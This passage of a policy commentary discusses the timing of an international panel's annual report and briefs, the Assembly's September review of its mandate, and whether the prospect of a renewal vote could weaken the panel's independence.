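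Timing will largely determine whether anyone can follow his advice. The Panel's first full annual report is due for the May meeting. If it appears only a few days beforehand, as the preliminary report did, governments will already have spent months working out their positions. The briefs could reach them sooner. The Panel could also finish its annual report in March, but its members would then have less time for outside review, and the preliminary report had too little.

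The Assembly can also use the September review to renew, change or end the Panel's mandate. By then the Panel will have produced the preliminary report, several briefs and, if it keeps to its schedule, one full report.

The Panel's members know that the states reading their work will also decide whether that work continues. No government can delete a sentence from their reports, but the members may still hesitate to write one that would lose them votes. A brief on capacity-building is likely to please most of the Assembly, while findings about the safeguards of American or Chinese companies could displease those companies' governments. The 2027 report will be a better test of the Panel's independence than the first, because the members will have had time to write it and will know that the vote is only months away.
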